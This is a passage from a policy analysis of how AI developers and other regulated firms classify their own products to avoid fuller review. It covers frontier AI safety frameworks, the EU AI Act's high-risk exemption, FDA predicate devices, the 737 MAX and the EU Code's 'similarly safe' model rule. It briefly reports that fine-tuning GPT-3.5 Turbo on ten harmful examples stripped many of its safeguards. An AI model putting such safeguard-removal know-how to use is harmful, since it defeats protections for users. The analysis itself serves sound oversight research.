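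Google's first answer would be inadequate even if it were accurate. The framework's trigger, as Gallagher quotes it, is a rise in performance, which can be large even when the underlying model stays the same. Part of the jump to 84.6% may come from comparing a mode that thinks for longer with one that doesn't, but it is still hard to call the increase immaterial without an explanation.

The second answer is better. The evidence doesn't show whether Google ran suitable new evaluations before the launch or relied on the old ones alone, so this case is best left open. If Google ran new ones, it did the review that its framework required, and the remaining complaint is that outsiders couldn't see the results. If it relied on the old ones alone, the case meets the test for evasion.

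### What triggers a full review, and who can make an exception

The four companies' frameworks use different triggers, so each company has to make a different judgment. xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty, so the argument was about which models it covered. Google has to decide whether an increase in performance is "material". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with, so someone has to judge whether that is plausible before the full tests.

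The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment of a model if its training used four times as much effective computation as the last assessed model, or after six months' worth of improvements from further training and better techniques. The time limit could trigger an assessment after a series of small updates that never reached the computation limit.

The companies make all of these decisions themselves. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Google uses internal governance bodies. xAI itself decided that its coding model fell outside the limit. Some outside assessors now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but they cannot veto a release.

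OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge doing so. This duty is sensible but narrow. OpenAI did not invoke the exception for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.3-Codex, because in both cases it said that the requirement had never applied. A company can avoid a duty to publish exceptions if it can call the same decision an interpretation. The duty would cover more if companies also had to publish each decision that a model falls outside a rule, with the reasons.

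A company can also change the rule itself. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

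Karnofsky's account is useful evidence about classification because he defended the change. When a strict rule applies to only one company, that company is at a serious disadvantage if it honestly classifies a model as dangerous. Dropping the rule removes the temptation to answer falsely, but also removes the protection. Anthropic didn't evade review by dropping its rule openly, just as a regulator doesn't evade review by relaxing its own rules. Unlike a regulator, though, Anthropic sells the models that its rules cover.

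Anthropic had also separated its voluntary policy from its legal duties. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding measures to them. Anthropic could therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaching the framework. Even a proven breach of the framework would cost the company little, since SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher cites revenue of nearly $20 billion a year for Anthropic in early 2026, which is about $1 million every half hour.

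## What happens when developers decide which review applies to them?

The EU's AI Act, like the AI companies' own safety policies, leaves most classification decisions to developers, but it makes some of them record their reasons, and a public authority can overrule them. In the United States, makers of food ingredients have more freedom, since they can declare a substance safe without telling anyone. Makers of products that combine a drug with a device have less, because the FDA decides which of its centers leads the review.

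### The high-risk list and its exemption

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system (usually its developer) must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. A system can be high-risk if it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside check of that product. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas that include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

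Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider can therefore change whether the same software counts as high-risk by describing it differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this. If a provider markets a system for almost any use, the Commission would treat it as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes the uses listed in Annex III. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to overcome because many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

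Article 6(3) still exempts a system on the list if it meets any one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, do preparatory work for a later assessment, or look for patterns in past decisions and not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The provider judges whether a condition applies and doesn't have to show separately that the system is safe. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their reliability or performance at work.

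### A recruitment tool that "only prepares"

Suppose a company sells Sift, a program that reads job applications for employers. Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers Sift. The company argues that Sift only prepares material for a human recruiter, who makes every decision.

The recruiter's presence doesn't take Sift off the list. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for. It can only help show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. The answer therefore depends on what Sift gives the recruiter.

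Sift qualifies for the exemption if it copies degrees and past jobs from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. It could also convert file formats or schedule interviews and still qualify. In its draft guidelines, the Commission calls the copying a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks, so it may have trouble telling the two apart.

Now the company adds a score for how well each applicant fits the job. This makes Sift high-risk, even if the recruiter can open every application and ignore the scores. In the Commission's view, a system evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, and a tool that produces a specific recommendation goes beyond preparatory work. The scores would probably also count as profiling, which rules out the exemption whatever the recruiter does. The law firm McCann FitzGerald says in *Employment Spotlight* that the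 exemption offers "limited relief".

A version without scores is harder to classify. Suppose Sift lists applicants in the order they applied but highlights the parts of each CV that match the job description. The company could call this a search function, which the Act's recitals treat as preparatory. But a recruiter with 400 CVs will probably start with the ones that have the most highlighting, so in practice the tool ranks them. The Commission does not accept sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" as a narrow procedural task, and by that reasoning this version is probably high-risk too. But the company makes the initial classification, and its reading isn't absurd.

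It might instead sell the database and a ranking module separately, and claim the exemption for the database. The Commission would assess the two together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, and it would do the same for AI agents that work together. This deals with one of Marlow's options, splitting a system into parts that each look harmless. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the Act.

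### What the provider has to record

A provider that claims the exemption must write an assessment before it puts the system on the market. According to the Commission, this should describe the system's purpose, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages buyers to check before they choose a product.

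The Commission had proposed to abolish this registration. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept it but shortened the form. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which set out the lawmakers' reasons, call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The Omnibus deleted two entries: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and a list of the countries where it is available. An outsider can still learn that Sift's maker claims the system does only preparatory work, but can no longer see the reasons for that claim. Authorities can demand the full assessment, but a rejected job applicant would have to persuade an authority to ask for it.

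The register also misses every provider that says its system falls outside Annex III. Sift's maker could sell the program to job seekers to help them rank vacancies and improve their CVs. The Commission puts such tools outside Annex III if only the candidate sees the results. The maker would then not have to register Sift, so if employers later began asking candidates for their Sift scores, the authority would have no entry to alert it.

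### Who checks a high-risk system

Even if the company classed Sift as high-risk, no outside reviewer would have to examine it before sale. For nearly every use in Annex III, including recruitment, providers check their own systems under Article 43 and declare that they comply. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers must use a notified body (an outside reviewer) unless they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU accepts as a way to meet the law) or common specifications that the Commission has adopted. If they have, they can choose between internal checks and a notified body.

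That condition could matter a lot, because the standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. If the others aren't ready when the high-risk duties begin, and the Commission hasn't adopted specifications in their place, makers of biometric systems will have no choice of review.

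Manufacturers follow the review procedure in their own sector's law. The Omnibus clarifies that if that law lets a manufacturer rely on standards instead of an outside reviewer, it can still do so after adding a high-risk AI component. However, it must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

A recruitment company that wrongly claims the exemption therefore avoids a lot of work, but no reviewer could have refused Sift under either classification. This makes misclassification less serious than evading a reviewer who could refuse approval. It also makes the authority's later check more important, because that may be the only outside check such a system ever gets.

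### Correcting a wrong classification

Article 80 of the Act sets out that later check. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements, whatever the reason for the error, and can set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. A provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the requirements also faces a fine, even if it then complies.

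Purpose therefore affects only the penalty, as it should, but it will be hard to prove. The obvious evidence is the written assessment, but the provider wrote it. A competent lawyer can draft an assessment that cites a plausible condition, and the provider can later use it to show good faith. An advertisement promising employers "your ten best candidates" would help prove that the classification was wrong, but the provider could blame its marketing department. An email that gave the cost of compliance as the reason for the classification, or an earlier draft that classed the same program as high-risk, would be much better evidence, but an authority would have to search the provider's records to find either.

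A rough calculation suggests how much depends on this proof. Suppose compliance costs €400,000, the upper estimate that Yew and colleagues cite, and the fine is €15 million, the Act's fixed maximum for breaches of a provider's high-risk duties. (For a large company, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.) A provider that misclassifies its system pays for compliance only if an authority catches it, and pays the fine only if the authority also proves its purpose. If authorities catch one misclassified system in twenty, misclassifying is cheaper on average unless they prove purpose in at least about half the cases they catch. If they catch one in fifty, it is cheaper even if they prove purpose every time. The calculation leaves out lost customers and lawsuits, which would make misclassifying less attractive, but it also assumes the maximum fine, and a smaller one would make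 misclassifying more attractive.

An authority might be able to impose an ordinary fine without proving that a provider misclassified its system to avoid the rules, because the provider still put the system on sale without meeting the duties that applied to it. But Article 80 deals with circumvention separately, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to give honest providers time to correct their mistakes.

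The EU's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the Omnibus makes any infringement of the Act punishable, regardless of the company's purpose. The AI Office can also enter business premises, examine records and question staff. OpenAI would be subject to those powers if it built a recruitment tool on one of its own models. A German start-up that built the same tool on OpenAI's model would normally answer to the Federal Network Agency, which Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) names as Germany's central supervisor for the Act.

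### Safety components and postponed duties

The Omnibus also gave manufacturers more say over what counts as a safety component. The original definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The amended definition keeps both parts but ties the safety function to the component's intended purpose, and the recitals confirm that the provider determines this purpose. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control no longer qualifies.

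A backstop limits this by treating a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it. Software that only decides which lift should answer a call isn't a safety component, because people just wait longer when it fails. If the same software also controls when the doors close, a fault could injure someone, so it is a safety component even if the manufacturer labels it "service efficiency". This is a sensible anti-avoidance rule because it depends on effects. However, the manufacturer applies it first, and an authority that disagrees about a lift has to use its more general powers over products, because Article 80 only covers exemptions from Annex III.

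None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Article 80 has applied since August 2026, but the exemption it polices does not start until December 2027, so there is no record of how well the article works.

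The delay gives companies a reason to launch early. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under the recitals, this exemption applies to each type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of Sift in November 2027 could keep selling the same version after the duties begin without classifying it.

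The Commission's guidelines are late too. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) says in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the delay played a key role in speeding the Omnibus through. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* that the final version had no formal timetable for adoption, though the plan was to adopt it before the duties apply. In mid-November Legal 500 still described the guidance as a draft.

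Companies probably need guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems under drafts of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The true share of unclear systems may be lower, since the study came before both the final text and the guidelines, and appliedAI's members would benefit from simpler rules. But if even a tenth of systems are still unclear, many providers accused of circumvention will be able to say that they were honestly unsure. Final guidelines should weaken that excuse. If the Commission listed scoring job applicants as high-risk, a company that does so could hardly claim to be confused.

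### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

In the United States, a new food additive needs the FDA's approval, but a 1958 law exempts any ingredient that qualified experts generally recognize as safe. The exemption makes sense for salt and vinegar, but companies also apply it to new substances, relying on their own staff or on experts they pay. They don't have to notify the FDA. If a company does and runs into difficult questions, it can ask the agency to stop evaluating the notice, and can still sell the ingredient if it still believes the exemption applies.

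No reliable count exists because companies needn't report these decisions. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and advocacy group, estimated in 2013 that companies had declared about 1,000 substances safe without telling the FDA. A year later the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wants stricter rules, identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that seemed to be on the market on this basis. The second figure is firmer, but it can only include substances that left some public trace.

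The decisions that companies do report are not very independent either. Neltner and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2013) examined 451 notices sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. In every case, the safety decision came from an employee of the manufacturer, an employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer had chosen, or a panel selected by the manufacturer or the firm. This doesn't prove that the ingredients were unsafe.

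The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2010 that the FDA's oversight did not ensure the safety of all these ingredients. The FDA generally knew nothing about the decisions that companies kept to themselves. It had not issued guidance on conflicts of interest among the companies' experts, and it did not systematically reconsider old decisions when new evidence appeared. The GAO recommended requiring companies to at least tell the FDA what each substance is and how they intend to use it. The FDA kept these notices voluntary in its final rule in 2016.

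In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending the self-declared route. The FDA then added a proposed rule to its agenda that would make notices mandatory. It aimed to publish the proposal in October 2025 but missed that date. Until such a rule takes effect, companies can keep making these decisions in private.

This system lets harmless ingredients reach the market quickly without taking up the FDA's time, but the FDA can't tell which ingredients deserve its attention. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil product that contained tara flour, an ingredient the FDA had not reviewed. Two years later the FDA concluded that tara flour did not meet the standard for the exemption. The EU's register would improve on this, because an authority could at least see who has claimed an exemption and start with the most doubtful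 claims. But the EU is in much the same position as the FDA when makers say their AI systems are not on the list at all.

### Products that the FDA assigns

A drug-coated stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, is both a drug and a device. The FDA reviews drugs and devices in different centers, which require different evidence, so a manufacturer may well prefer one center over the other. The FDA chooses the lead center based on the product's primary mode of action, the action that contributes most to its intended effect. A stent works mainly by holding the artery open, so the device center leads and consults the drug center about the coating. If an implant's main purpose were to release chemotherapy, the drug center would lead.

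When it is unclear or disputed which FDA center should review a product, the manufacturer can file a request with its own recommendation, and the FDA has 60 days to decide. If the FDA can't identify a primary mode of action, it considers which center handles similar products, and then which has the most expertise in the main safety questions. It can change its decision later only with the manufacturer's consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence. This gives the manufacturer some certainty but also prevents it from switching centers on its own after a poor reception.

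Officials can misclassify products too. Prevor, a French company, wanted the FDA to treat Diphoterine, a spray for rinsing chemical splashes off the skin, as a device, because it works mostly by washing the chemical away. The FDA assigned it to the drug center because it also neutralises the chemical. A federal judge set that decision aside in 2012, and did so again in 2014 after the FDA reached the same result. If companies could classify their own products, Prevor would have been spared years of argument over which review the spray should have, but a less scrupulous company could have used the same freedom to avoid a review its product needed.

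The FDA's approach still depends partly on how the manufacturer describes its product, but an official examines the description before anyone uses the product, and a misclassified product still goes to a reviewer who can reject it. Under the food exemption or Article 6(3), a misclassified product may get no outside review at all, so official classification would arguably be more useful there, but it would also cost much more. An office that had to classify every AI program for scheduling interviews would spend most of its time confirming obvious answers and would probably cause delays. If the FDA misses its 60-day deadline, the manufacturer's own recommendation becomes the decision, so an understaffed agency can end up with self-classification anyway.

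## When can a changed product rely on an earlier approval?

Manufacturers keep changing products after a regulator has approved them, for example to fix a fault or add a new size, and most of these changes are harmless. If every change needed a full review, patients would wait longer for better devices, and companies might leave known faults alone because fixing them would cost too much. Regulators therefore let a changed product rely partly on the earlier approval and mainly review what is different.

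Whether a changed product can rely on an earlier approval depends largely on which earlier version the reviewer compares it with. Suppose a reviewer accepts any version whose risk is at most 10% higher than that of the version before. If eight changes in a row each raise the risk by 10%, the final risk is more than twice the original. A reviewer who applied the same limit to the increase over the original version would have refused the second change, because the total increase would then have been 21%.

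### Substantial equivalence

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must show with its own evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on the market, called a predicate, and argues that its own device is "substantially equivalent" to it.

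To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most submissions include no clinical trial.

The predicate may never have had a thorough review either. When Congress set up this system in 1976, devices already on sale could stay on sale and serve as predicates. A device the FDA clears by comparison with one of them can then be the predicate for another, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product that no regulator ever tested.

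The 510(k) route saves reviewers a lot of work. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k). *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a systematic review, cites a government audit that counted 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007, compared with 217 original applications for premarket approval. At the Court's figures, those 13,199 submissions would have required about 26 full-time reviewers through 510(k) and nearly 1,600 through premarket approval.

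The same audit found 342 submissions for Class III devices that went through 510(k), the easier route, although their class normally called for premarket approval. The FDA cleared 228 of them. Congress had allowed this for older types of device until the FDA either required premarket approval for them or moved them to a lower class. For some types, the FDA had done neither for decades.

The FDA has cleared many surgical meshes that relied on earlier products with little public evidence of safety. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines the public files of 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, meaning later products whose clearance traces back to them. Two of the 11, including Mersilene Mesh with its 183 descendants, were on sale before 1976, so the FDA's website has no safety data on them. Six had no public summary, and the summaries for the other three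 mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details of them and no clinical data. The FDA may have seen evidence that it didn't publish, but a surgeon choosing a mesh could not have checked.

### The ancestry of a metal hip

The best-known chain is that of the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. DePuy, the Johnson & Johnson company that made it, recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. British registry data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

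Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the hip's predicates back through the FDA's records. They found 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including 52 different cups and 15 different heads and sleeves. The earliest were metal hips from before 1976, a type surgeons had largely abandoned in favour of metal on plastic. No clinical study had shown that the final combination was safe. Each comparison could be reasonable on its own, because one predicate had a similar cup and another had a similar head, but the parts wear against each other inside a patient and their safety depends on how they fit together.

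The ASR also shows that two channels can reach different results on nearly the same product. DePuy sold a resurfacing version abroad that used the same cup but kept more of the patient's thigh bone. That version needed premarket approval in the United States. According to a 2012 New York Times report, the FDA told DePuy in 2009 that it could not approve the resurfacing implant on the data submitted, while the ASR XL stayed on sale.

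One device's ancestry can't show how often the route fails, since the device was chosen after it was known to have failed. It does show that a device that later failed could reach the market through this route without anyone breaking a rule. In 2016 the FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips.

### Predicates that were themselves recalled

A recall does not normally stop a device from serving as a predicate. The law excludes a device only if the FDA itself removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded, and most recalls are voluntary.

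*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and for 50 of the 104, at least one of those newer devices also had a Class I recall. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

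The 44% is the share of recalled devices that relied on a recalled predicate, not the share of all new devices that do. The 6.4 figure is more informative, but it doesn't show that the choice of predicate caused the later recall. A family of infusion pumps may have repeated recalls because pumps are hard to make safely, whichever predicate each application names. Even so, a recalled predicate is a useful warning sign, and a reviewer can check for one in minutes.

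Serious recalls are also rare. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 197 of 3,194 devices (6.2%) had been recalled, but only 11 (0.3%) had a Class I recall. Even if a recalled predicate made a Class I recall 6.4 times as likely, the risk would be only about 2%.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed 28,556 devices. Of those recalled, 97% had come through 510(k), but devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall compared with 510(k) devices. The 97% mostly reflects how many devices use 510(k), the easier route. The higher hazard after premarket approval probably reflects the kinds of devices that go through it, such as heart valves and defibrillators, whose failure can kill. Neither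 result shows what would happen if the same device took the other route, which is the comparison that matters for channel-switching.

Premarket approval also has an easier route for changes, called a supplement. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) found that 77 original approvals for pacemakers, defibrillators and related implants had led to 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 for each original. Manufacturers could get many of these supplements without new human trials. A product can therefore pass the stricter review once and then gradually become different from the version that was reviewed.

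### AI devices and changes approved in advance

AI-based medical devices depend heavily on predicates. About 97% of those on the FDA's public list by 2025 had come through 510(k). Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicate networks of cleared AI devices and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate without any AI. This is easier to defend if the older device did the same job, for example by measuring the same structure on the same kind of scan. But conventional software and a trained model fail in different ways. A model may do well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly on images from another scanner, and comparing intended uses won't reveal that.

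AI software also changes more often than a hip implant does. After clearance, a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But the manufacturer decides whether a change meets that description, and if it decides the change does not, it only needs to keep a record of it.

Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in its original submission which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. A company whose software finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company couldn't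 use that plan to add tumour detection, because the device has to keep its intended use.

The law also addresses drift by allowing only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before the planned changes to serve as another device's predicate. Even if a developer has retrained its device ten times, a competitor still has to compare its own product with the version that the FDA examined.

### The 737 MAX

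Aviation has a different default, under which an altered aircraft must meet the latest safety standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants each aircraft design a type certificate. When a manufacturer alters the design, the FAA's changed product rule lets it keep to older standards if the change is not significant, if the change doesn't affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete new investigation.

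The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017, it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines and mounted them higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

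Boeing had a strong reason to make the new system, MCAS, seem minor. It had told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots did need it. The 2020 report of the US House Transportation Committee describes a 2013 discussion in which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system.

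A specialised FAA group, separate from the officials who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, decided what training pilots needed. MCAS was originally meant to act only in fast, tight manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it use a single sensor's reading to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Boeing told some of the airworthiness officials about the extension, but it admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group about it. That group required only a computer course and left MCAS out of its report, and Boeing did not explain the system in the pilots' manual.

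In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights. The pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people. A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots, of fraud in 2022, so what he knew and intended is somewhat uncertain. It is clearer that the group deciding on training worked from an outdated description of the software.

Treating the MAX as a variant meant that Boeing benefited from its similarity to the earlier aircraft, and each difference Boeing admitted threatened to reduce that benefit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, concluded in 2019 that the rule did not adequately address how changes interact across the whole aircraft. The amended certificate did not cause the crashes by itself, and reviewers of an entirely new aircraft could also have missed a fault in MCAS.

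Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and penalizes them for concealing these systems. The Act directed the FAA to revise the changed product rule to require evaluating changes in the context of the whole aircraft. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their crew alerts met modern standards.

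Implementation has been uneven. Two more versions of the MAX were still uncertified when that deadline came, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. In August 2024 the FAA finalised stricter rules on how manufacturers analyse failures across an aircraft's systems, but four years after the Act it had still not finished revising the changed product rule.

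### When a modified AI model counts as new

In the EU, whether a changed AI model counts as a new one depends mainly on who changed it. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and it remains the same model whatever the original developer later does to it, before or after release.

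Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* explains that the draft guidelines separated distinct models from new versions and required each distinct model with systemic risk to have its own risk assessment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts, notes that under the final guidelines, by contrast, the original developer's further work never creates a new model.

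This prevents one kind of evasion, since the developer can't escape its duties by renaming a model halfway through. But it also means there is no fixed point at which the developer must start a new assessment. The European Commission instead expects continuous assessment, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. A company that exceeds the threshold for such a model must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself.

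Almost nobody crosses this threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission describes it as high and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. For example, if a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, an outsider could use 9 × 10^24 operations to change it without becoming the provider. That is 90 times the amount of training at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

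Computation is also a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed many of its safeguards. That change would fall far below the one-third threshold. The Commission calls the threshold an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so an authority could still reach a different conclusion. But a company deciding for itself whether it has new duties will probably apply only the threshold.

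### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains the closest thing in AI rules to a predicate. Its safety chapter sets out how a developer can rely on an earlier model when assessing a new one's systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The earlier model is the "safe reference model", and the new one is a "similarly safe or safer model". The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

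A reference model has to meet three conditions. It must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the Code assumes that developers know this about their own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

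The new model then has to meet three more:

- After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant benchmark in a set of light but state-of-the-art ones. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
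- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it is greater.

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If it succeeds, several duties fall away.

| Duty | Effect of qualifying |
|---|---|
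| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| An updated report every six months on the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| A public summary of the model's safety report | Not required |
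| A public summary of the company's safety framework | Not required if all its models qualify |
| Internal evaluation and a report to the AI Office before release | Still required |

The developer must also justify in its report its claim that the model meets each condition. This is better than the food-ingredient exemption in the United States, where a company can keep the whole decision private, because a competent official could read the justification and reject it. But the AI Office doesn't have to agree before the model goes on sale, and the public may see neither the claim nor the evidence.

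There is a good case for some shortcut of this kind. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk within months. Many of them will be less capable than models that outsiders have already tested. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and confirming that a small model is weaker than its predecessor takes time they could spend testing the most dangerous models.

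A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, which resembles the treatment of devices from before 1976. This exception matters less than the device rule did, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference, and the best models have improved so much since July 2025 that an older reference is useless for any model near the frontier.

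Chains of approvals, in which each model relies on the one before it, are a more serious worry. Suppose Marlow, the invented company from earlier, has outside experts evaluate Wren, releases Wren 2 as similarly safe, and then wants to use Wren 2 as the reference for Wren 3. A reference must have completed the full assessment, and Marlow could argue that Wren 2 did so because it met all the Code's requirements. The AI Office could reply that Wren 2 skipped part of the process, since the Code refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. The Code is unclear on this point. On Marlow's reading, each model could be slightly more capable than the last, and no outsider would have examined any of them since Wren. The AI Office's reading is safer and adds little work, since Marlow could compare Wren 3 with Wren instead.

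If an update materially changes what a model can do, including through new tools or more computation at the time of use, Samwald and colleagues require the developer to complete the full assessment before releasing it, rather than rely on an earlier approval. This rule would cover a dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think, provided the developer accepts that the change is material.

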